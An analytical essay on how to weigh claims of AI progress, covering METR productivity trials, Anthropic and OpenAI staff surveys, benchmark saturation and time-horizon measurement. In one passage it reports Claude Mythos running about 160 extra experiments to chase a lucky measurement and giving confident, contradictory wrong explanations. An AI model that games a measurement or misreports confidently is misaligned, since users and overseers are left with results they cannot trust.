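Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, using a small part of Lean called the kernel. The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and different versions are unlikely to share the same bug (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

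Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about such a proof, which Torres (2026) lists in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. They are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem it is supposed to prove, whether that theorem as written in Lean means what mathematicians mean by it, and whether a bug in the kernel could have let a false proof through. The third question matters because even a perfect proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as Lean's main mathematical library defines it, and found that it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The day after the announcement, the communities that maintain Lean and its library certified both the statement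 and the proof as correct after using several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, however many attempts failed first. By contrast, on the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo for human readers. Within hours, people using AI models were reporting problems in it.

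The checks don't show who did what. The proof and the record of its release are enough to support "Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis", but "Claude can prove the Riemann hypothesis" depends on how much help Claude had, and the evidence for that is mainly Alpöge's own description. He dates the concentrated work from 6 October to 16 November. By his account, he set the direction, and Claude suggested key ideas for combining existing techniques and "far outpaced me near the finish line". He works for the company that makes Claude, which is a reason for caution. But he also admits that the proof uses mathematics he has not mastered, which mathematicians don't usually say about their own greatest result. It is hard to see how he could have supplied those parts himself.

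Kirgis and colleagues avoided memorisation by using unpublished papers. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation here, because nobody had published a correct proof for Claude to copy, though Claude may have learned every technique in the proof from published work.

Claude's success on one problem, with an expert guiding the work for weeks, doesn't show how often it would solve other famous problems or succeed with a less expert partner. According to Torres, OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, and Quanta Magazine contrasted these with Alpöge's long collaboration. A single prompt leaves much less room for a person to supply the ideas. To calculate a success rate from those 377 results, a reader would need to know how many problems the model had tried.

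## Impressions, staff surveys and trials of how much AI helps

In METR's first randomised trial, expert programmers were confident but wrong that AI made them faster, a belief that people who use AI every day often hold with certainty. METR considers the detailed measurements from its second trial unreliable. Anthropic now relies heavily on staff opinion to judge whether a model is dangerous, because few of its formal tests are still hard enough to settle the question.

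### A trial that contradicted its participants

METR tested how AI tools from February to June 2025 affected the productivity of 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). All of them regularly contributed to large open-source projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task.

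The programmers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI is the percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them more for better predictions. The last column of the table applies each figure to a job that takes an hour without AI.

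| Source | Change in time | The one-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The jobs done with AI took 34% longer, but the programmers' own forecasts suggest that these jobs happened to be slightly harder. Correcting for this reduced the figure to 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This interval only just excludes no effect, but it easily excludes a 20% time saving. The evidence that programmers misjudged AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

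The programmers misjudged the effect of AI, but they had a fair idea of which jobs would be long. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

Screen recordings suggest how programmers could have overestimated their speed with AI. When they used it, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some also found the work less tiring with AI, which may have made them think it was faster.

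Measuring lines of code would have given the opposite impression, because programmers wrote 47% more of them, relative to the forecast length of the job, when they could use AI. Other researchers who measured productivity by lines of code or changes submitted had found gains of 14% to 51%. Becker and colleagues defined the jobs before the coin toss, so that longer code could not count as more work done.

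The result applies to people who know their code extremely well. The projects averaged more than a million lines, the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge that contributors had built up, and programmers slowed more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows most programmers. Earlier experiments found that AI saved a lot of time on small, self-contained tasks, and today's models are much stronger than those in the trial.

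Even so, the trial is the best argument for the strict rule in this area. The programmers were experts with no product to sell, and they had just spent many hours using the tools, but their average estimate was still wrong by 39 percentage points. However, their 20% estimate is also a number produced by a method anyone can describe: METR asked them. The strict rule would catch this mistake only if readers treat a survey of impressions as measuring what people believe, rather than how fast they work.

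### A trial that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the 47 new ones, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero. METR calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

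By then many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to join the trial or stay in it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more of them refuse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

The coin toss can't correct for this, because it comes after the developer has chosen what to submit. Suppose a developer has ten jobs, each of which would take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to half an hour each, reducing the total from 20 hours to 17, or by 15%. If the developer keeps those two jobs out of the trial, METR will see only the eight that AI doesn't help with and will find no effect.

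Missing participants bias the result in the same way. If AI saves seven developers 5% of their time and three others 50%, the average saving is 18.5%. If those three refuse to take part, the measured average falls to 5%.

Developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If developers tended to abandon the longest of these tasks, the completed ones would make work without AI look quicker than it is.

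METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the benefit, because developers held back tasks on which they expected AI to help. This reasoning assumes that developers have some idea of which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial showed how wrong their expectations can be, and if those expectations had no relation to the truth, holding tasks back would not bias the estimate. But developers are more likely to be right about large differences. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, and is unlikely to have imagined such a large difference.

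Other problems could make the estimate too high or too low. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some also reported that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. If it was worse with AI, the measured time saving overstates how much AI helped.

There is some evidence of a change since the first trial. If we treat the 19% increase in the first trial and the 18% cut among returning developers as independent results, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. METR thinks it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this mostly on conversations with participants, and considers the new data only very weak evidence of the size of the change.

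The second trial shows a limit of the strict rule. METR stated its metric and method, gave intervals and published the data, so the claim that AI saved new recruits 4% of their time meets the rule. The claim that the true saving was larger has no metric, because it is based on interviews and on reasoning about who did not take part, but it is more likely to be true. A reader who followed the rule and accepted only the first claim would probably underestimate how useful the tools were.

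METR is considering several new experiment designs, each with a weakness. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but would make the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would also reduce the holding back of tasks, but even more people would probably refuse to take part. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to accept a few days without AI.

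### Sixteen opinions on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic needed to know whether its models could automate AI research, which is even harder to test. Its safety policy treats a model that could do this as a serious risk because it could speed up the development of its successors. The company used to test for this ability with automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not replace a researcher. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of these tests, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

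The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the model's system card, in which estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 people surveyed gave an estimate and only one said 700%, leaving that person out would reduce the mean to about 115%.

The safety judgement depended instead on whether participants thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher (an L4 at Anthropic) within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic's February risk report said that none of them believed the model met this threshold.

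METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined this evidence, including the survey questions, which Anthropic had not published. One of its main complaints is that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. A company trying to show that a risk is very low needs to tell these two people apart. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people give any percentage.

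The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it in deciding whether to rule out a higher danger level. The table with the crucial question had a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small number of participants minor problems.

Five of the 16 did not at first choose the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic may well be right about those five, but it followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. People can misread a question in either direction, and this follow-up could not show whether any of the other 11 had pictured too hard a threshold. METR saw summaries of the conversations with the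 five and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and included them in its statement that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR dropped this objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

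METR also doubted the method as a whole, because its own first trial suggested that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly. And it questioned whether the conclusion followed from the survey, because AI that cannot replace researchers might still carry out all their experiments while people choose the direction, which could speed up progress enough to be dangerous.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR had run its own tests, and the model had been on public sale for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's original evidence. A reader who rejected the conclusion because of the survey's faults would have been wrong about the model, so it is worth looking for other evidence when a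 claim's support is weak. METR could do this partly because the model was public.

Anthropic gave METR confidential material and could have vetoed publication of the review. It did not use the veto or remove anything, and the published criticism is severe. Later judgements may get less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's next risk report covers events up to 15 July 2026, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of it but did not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

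### Eighteen opinions on Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders had even less evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, which was unreleased. Anthropic surveyed 18 people for the April 2026 system card. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could do so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

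Before the follow-up, five of 16 people had given one of the more worrying answers about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 gave one about Mythos. Mythos was a much stronger model, so if the questions were comparable, the survey barely detected a large improvement. With so few answers, chance could hide a real change in opinion. A larger survey would measure more precisely what share of staff hold a view, but the view could still be wrong.

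The main reason Anthropic gave for its conclusion, ahead of the survey, was that staff had used Mythos extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic called the judgement informed but admitted that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model does very well on any task defined clearly enough for a formal test.

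Anthropic described three failures by Mythos as examples. In the first, Mythos wrote a tutorial on computer chips, and the user caught four factual errors in it despite asking twice for fact-checking. In the second, it gave two confident but contradictory explanations of a rule in Anthropic's own software interface. When the user asked it to test the rule, a single test showed that the rule did not exist. In the third, it ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimisation task, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

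Unlike the survey, these examples let outsiders judge what kind of mistakes the model makes, but they don't show how often it makes them. Anthropic chose cases that it considered representative and that were easy to share, and readers can't check how representative they are. A model can also make such mistakes and still speed up research a great deal.

An outside test, unlike the survey, clearly separated Mythos from Opus 4.6. Testers gave both models an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution contains five key insights. Mythos found four and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to come up with, test and implement the insights that Mythos found. But the test used only one problem, which had a clear goal and quick feedback that much research lacks.

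In the first weeks of internal use, several Anthropic staff reported that Mythos had independently made a major contribution to research. Anthropic investigated each case and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, the full history of the work made it unclear who deserved the credit.

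This is useful evidence that people's first impressions exaggerate how much AI helps, even when they are well placed to judge it. Anthropic concedes that it concentrated on positive claims. It probably would not have checked a mistaken report that Mythos contributed nothing to a project, so it would have found only the errors that made the model look better than it was. The follow-up to the Opus survey had the same weakness. Anthropic also does not say how many claims it examined, so readers can't tell how common the exaggeration was.

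### What "4x" could mean

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos than they would be with no AI. The answers varied widely, but their geometric mean was about 4 times. (The geometric mean of *n* answers is the *n*th root of their product, and very high answers raise it less than they raise an ordinary average.) Anthropic wrote that it took this figure seriously and that the figure matched the company's own experience.

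The AI safety organisation Redwood Research replied that nobody outside Anthropic could know what the figure meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* distinguishes four things that people might have in mind:

| Notion of uplift | Question |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | If nobody had AI, how many times faster would everyone have to work to be as useful as they are now? |
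| Parallel labour acceleration | If nobody had AI, how many times as many similar staff would the company need? |
| Current work acceleration | How many times as long would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Share of work done by AI | How much of the output, such as lines of code, did AI produce? |

The answers can differ greatly for the same person. A researcher might spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week on meetings and planning, which AI doesn't speed up, and the other 20 using AI to make charts and software tools that would have taken her 140 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 160 hours without AI, so her current work acceleration is 4. But without AI she would not have made most of those charts. If the charts and tools are worth only as much to the company as 40 hours of her ordinary work, the company has gained the equivalent of a 60-hour week from her, and her serial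 labour acceleration is 1.5.

The share of work done by AI is even harder to convert into a speedup. If writing code takes up 30% of a job and AI takes over nine-tenths of the coding without using any of the worker's time, the job still takes 73% as long as before. The whole job is then about 1.4 times as fast, although the coding alone is 10 times as fast.

Redwood Research thinks a true fourfold serial acceleration is very unlikely. Its own guess, which it describes as low-confidence and low-precision, is a factor of about 1.55. It gives no survey or measurement for this number, so the guess is no better than Anthropic's figure under the strict rule. But it does say exactly what the number refers to, so a later study could show that it was wrong.

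The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of AI progress as a whole. Redwood Research estimates the link between the two as follows, where labour and compute are multiples of their former levels:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If staff become four times as fast but have the same computers for their experiments, research speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to this kind of research and one-third to larger training runs, which don't speed up. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as dramatic. If staff become only 1.55 times as fast, overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast.

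The exponent is also a guess. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. If staff work four times as fast, those exponents imply that overall progress runs at between 1.3 and 2.1 times its former speed, a range that includes Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic argued that productivity on individual tasks does not translate directly into progress, because promising ideas also need computing power to test them. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research puts the requirement at about 5 times. Under Redwood's formula, a 40-fold acceleration would only double the pace if the exponent were about 0.25, slightly below the lowest value Redwood considers plausible. The two positions are easier to reconcile if Anthropic's staff were reporting something weaker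 than serial acceleration, such as how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. Outsiders can't tell whether they were, because they don't have the wording of the question staff were asked.

Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish that wording and to say how long people spent answering. It would also like senior staff to give their own estimates under a precise definition, and would rather hear from employees who have thought hard about the different notions than from an unbiased sample. METR had recommended larger samples, which would reduce the influence of chance but would not help if people misunderstood the question. By Anthropic's account, several of the 16 people in the Opus survey misunderstood it.

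### Counting finished tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried to measure what agents do in its research organisation as well as what staff think of them. In November 2026 it reported that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks agents completed without help had risen from 23% to 46%. These figures come from real assignments, which are numerous enough to break down by type. Agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training or testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

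The comparison over time is less reliable than the breakdown, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The figures understate the gain if researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. The developers in METR's second trial also chose tasks according to what they expected of AI, but their choices probably made AI look less useful than it was.

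Success rates can also overstate what agents do on their own if they count tasks where people helped. In September, OpenAI's data showed that someone had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reported. At that rate, if agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help.

A success rate leaves out the time people spend instructing the agent and checking its work, so it does not measure uplift. Suppose 100 tasks would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in all. With an agent, the person spends half an hour per task on instructions and checking, then does the failed tasks by hand. At a success rate of 23%, the total is 281 hours, a saving of 6%. At 46%, it is 212 hours, a saving of 29%. But if instructions and checking take an hour and a half per task, the total is 312 hours even at the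 higher success rate, slightly slower than working without the agent. OpenAI did not run a trial in which some researchers worked without AI, so its figures cannot show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

Success rates on real work provide a check on forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam calculates that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear or impossible assignments, and that the figure at Google is about nine minutes. Forecasts that convert capability index scores into task lengths give figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist at an AI company may do the same task much faster. METR estimates that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave a gap of at least a factor of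 three or four.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people in its research organisation, asking what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. It did not ask them to estimate a speedup. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 40% is the most they would give up, a team of 60 with agents is about as good as a team of 100 without them. That implies a parallel labour acceleration of 100/60, or about 1.7. Redwood Research considers extra staff much less useful than faster staff, so the equivalent serial figure would be lower, and well below 4.

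This comparison is rough because it involves a different company and different models, and some people may have assumed that they could fall back on older AI tools. The question was also hypothetical, and METR's programmers misjudged the value of AI even after using it. But answering it requires people to think about what they would lose, which makes it harder to rely on a vague sense of being much faster. Infobae reported that in another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. That result doesn't show how much better they thought the newest model was.

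OpenAI still had to rely on researchers' recollections to find out who had supplied the ideas behind its models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, those working on pretraining said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's Codex agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Anthropic's experience with Mythos suggests that examining the full record might reduce some of the credit given to Codex. It might also uncover contributions from Codex that the researchers forgot or took for their own. OpenAI could check this for GPT-6.2 Astra because it has the logs of those conversations.

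## How a strict rule can miss real progress

AI systems can improve without anyone having a number to prove it. The best models may already score near the maximum on the existing test, the task may have no agreed standard of success, or researchers may still be building a suitable test. A reader who rejects every claim that lacks a stated metric and method will therefore reject some true ones. The harm this does depends on what the reader has to decide.

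### When models outgrow a test

MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions published in 2020, was once the usual way to compare language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so it is almost impossible to score much above 93% without cheating, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Someone who looked only at MMLU would have missed much of the progress after GPT-4. METR estimates that GPT-4 could handle programming tasks that take a human about 4 minutes, while OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, could handle tasks that take 40 minutes.

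Benchmarks with harder questions don't always take longer to saturate. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the most difficult part of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated after 14 months. The revision can't explain much of the rise, because even if Epoch had removed half the problems and the early models had failed all of those, the starting score would have been only about 10%.

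Any later model can beat Astra's Tier 4 score by at most 2.4 points. Two months afterwards, Levent Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found. No Tier 4 score could have distinguished a model able to contribute to that proof from one that had just finished the tier. A sceptic who asked for a higher benchmark score before believing that AI had got better at mathematics would have wanted evidence that the benchmark could no longer provide.

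### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, because its unit is the time a person needs for a task. METR hires people with relevant expertise to do many of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the other tasks, it estimates the time. A model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

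probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 70 minutes, and a third of the time on tasks that take them 40 hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

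METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so METR needs many tasks that the model fails to estimate it, and it had few. Its collection, updated in January (METR, 2026), had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more and none would take more than 30. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

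METR calculates the interval by drawing random samples from its own tasks and attempts, refitting the curve to each sample, and measuring how much the horizon changes. Some samples include hardly any long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. For those samples, the fitted curve falls to 50% only far beyond the longest task in the collection, so the upper limit reaches 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. METR lowered the estimate to 12 hours in March after correcting a mistake in the curve fitting.

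The human times are also uncertain. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that about 80% of its estimated times were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 20 hours might really take five. METR also tried other reasonable choices in that analysis. Using only the tasks it keeps private cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success cut it to 9 hours, even though that change can only add successes, because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors complains that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

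GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 5.9 hours, roughly half that of Opus 4.6. The data can't establish that progress was speeding up, though enthusiasts took the doubling as a sign that it was. But the fact that 5.9 hours lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6 doesn't justify a sceptic in concluding that nothing had improved. The interval mostly reflects how the estimate might change with a different set of tasks, and both models attempted the same tasks. As with GPQA, a proper comparison requires looking at which tasks each model passed.

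A test that is running out of hard tasks can also understate progress. When METR added long tasks and repaired others in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ in difficulty from the old ones, so part of the apparent speedup comes from the choice of tasks.

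Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks had run out only for people who accept a 50% success rate. At 80%, Naam gives Mythos a horizon of four hours, and METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was a little over one hour. A buyer who needs reliable work could therefore still see the improvement, and should prefer the 80% figure. That figure is less useful to a safety team, which may need to worry about something a model does only occasionally.

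METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so METR knows less about how long the longest tasks take people.

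### Work without a pass mark

METR can time a week of programming and let a program check the result. The choice of a research question is much harder to score, because competent people disagree about which questions are good. The critic Nathan Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that automatic scoring also shapes the tasks, which leave less room for judgement and don't require the model to interact with anyone else.

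In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers judge them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. A metric that counted only designs METR would use would therefore be zero and show no progress. Yet the judges saw an improvement, rating the work of models from a year ago "clearly below the bar" and that of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

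Those ratings are a ranking, so they can't show how fast models are improving. There were also few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends for this kind of work to remain hard to establish. But discarding the ratings because they lack a proper scale would leave only the zero, which is less informative.

Researchers can sometimes replace a pass mark with a graded result. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and AI agents achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure METR calls very uncertain. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, and above that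 budget people were still the better investment. A test that required a 5% gain would have failed all four models and hidden the difference between them. However, the method only works when researchers can measure the outcome in small steps, which they can't do for a philosophical argument.

For work of that kind, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests using systems in which people already judge one another. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. An AI system could also try to publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. These judgments would be noisier than a benchmark score. The two NeurIPS committees, for example, disagreed about half of the accepted papers. But readers would at least know what it usually takes for a person to succeed.

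### Tests that arrive late

Lee estimates that METR would have to pay at least $8,000 for one person to attempt a 160-hour task, at its minimum rate of $50 an hour. Having two people each attempt 50 such tasks would cost $800,000, not counting the cost of designing them. Each attempt would take four working weeks, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to it.

Models improve while researchers build the test. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and a test takes *m* months to build, the horizon grows in the meantime by a factor of:

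growth during construction = 2^(*m*/*d*)

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 3.2 times while a task collection is built over six months, and about tenfold if building takes a year. If METR designs a collection whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon, the horizon will reach those tasks in 7.2 months. If the collection takes six months to build, it will bracket the best models for about five weeks once finished.

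Running an existing test also takes time. METR needs at least a week or two for each model, and for a while it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Those gaps are not evidence that the models were weak, and METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems.

Reviews of the evidence come out later still. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, was published in January 2025. By October its leaders had published an extra update because one report a year was too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. A policymaker relying on the January edition in October would have had carefully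 reviewed but badly outdated evidence.

### Why unmeasured abilities may lag

We should expect AI to improve faster at measured abilities than at unmeasured ones, because developers train models on the kinds of task they can score. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and a program can supply millions of rewards for code or mathematics but not for a sensible choice of research direction. Engineers can also use a benchmark to check quickly whether a change to the model has helped. Measured abilities are therefore a biased sample, so we can't assume that the rest are improving just as fast.

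If a measured ability doubles every four months and an unmeasured one doubles every eight, after a year the first will have grown eightfold and the second 2.8-fold. Using the first to estimate the second would overstate the second's growth by a factor of nearly three.

Models did worse on METR's judgement tasks than on coding, which fits this argument. Naam's comparison of benchmark forecasts with real work at OpenAI fits it too. The forecasts were already much too high in June, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since. OpenAI's researchers are more specialised than the people METR times, which could explain the gap but hardly its growth. However, the work that researchers delegate may have changed, so the size of the trend is uncertain.

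Success rates on real work at OpenAI rose a good deal between March and October, so there has been progress on messier tasks, though it has been slower than forecast. Developers also have private tests, so they may be training models for abilities that outsiders can't measure.

The plausibility of a claim about unmeasured progress also depends on why the measurement is missing. Developers kept training models in mathematics after models reached the top of the FrontierMath Tier 4 scale, so there is good reason to expect further gains that the test can't measure. There is much less reason to expect equal gains in judging philosophical arguments, a skill few developers know how to train. The claim that models have kept improving since they finished a test is therefore more plausible than the claim that they have become wise in a way no test can show.

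### How sure one needs to be

A reader who can't wait for a good test has to act on a probability. Let *p* be the probability that a capability claim is true. Acting on the claim risks a false acceptance, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of that error. Not acting risks a false rejection, with an expected cost of *p* times the cost of that one. Acting is better when:

*p* > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

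Suppose a firm is considering an AI system to process its invoices. If it buys a system that doesn't work, it will lose $90,000. If it turns down one that works, it will miss out on $10,000 of savings. The first mistake costs nine times as much as the second, so the firm should buy only if it is more than 90% sure that the system works.

A safety team may lose more by dismissing a true claim than by accepting a false one. Suppose it hears that a new model can break into company networks. Adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary would cost $1 million, while releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $9 million of damage. The team should add the safeguards if it thinks the claim has more than a 10% chance of being true.

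The firm and the team can agree about how good the evidence is and still be right to act differently. Suppose each puts the probability of its claim at 50%. The firm should decline, because it would lose $45,000 on average by buying and $5,000 by declining. The team should add safeguards, because it would lose $500,000 on average by adding them and $4.5 million by leaving them out.

They may also be able to pay for a test. A perfect test would be worth at most the expected cost of the best choice without it, which is $5,000 for the firm and $500,000 for the team. It would be worth most when the probability is at the threshold, which is 10% for the team. At that point the team expects to lose $900,000 whichever choice it makes, so it should be willing to pay nearly that much for the test. If the test takes three months, the team also has to consider what could happen during that time.

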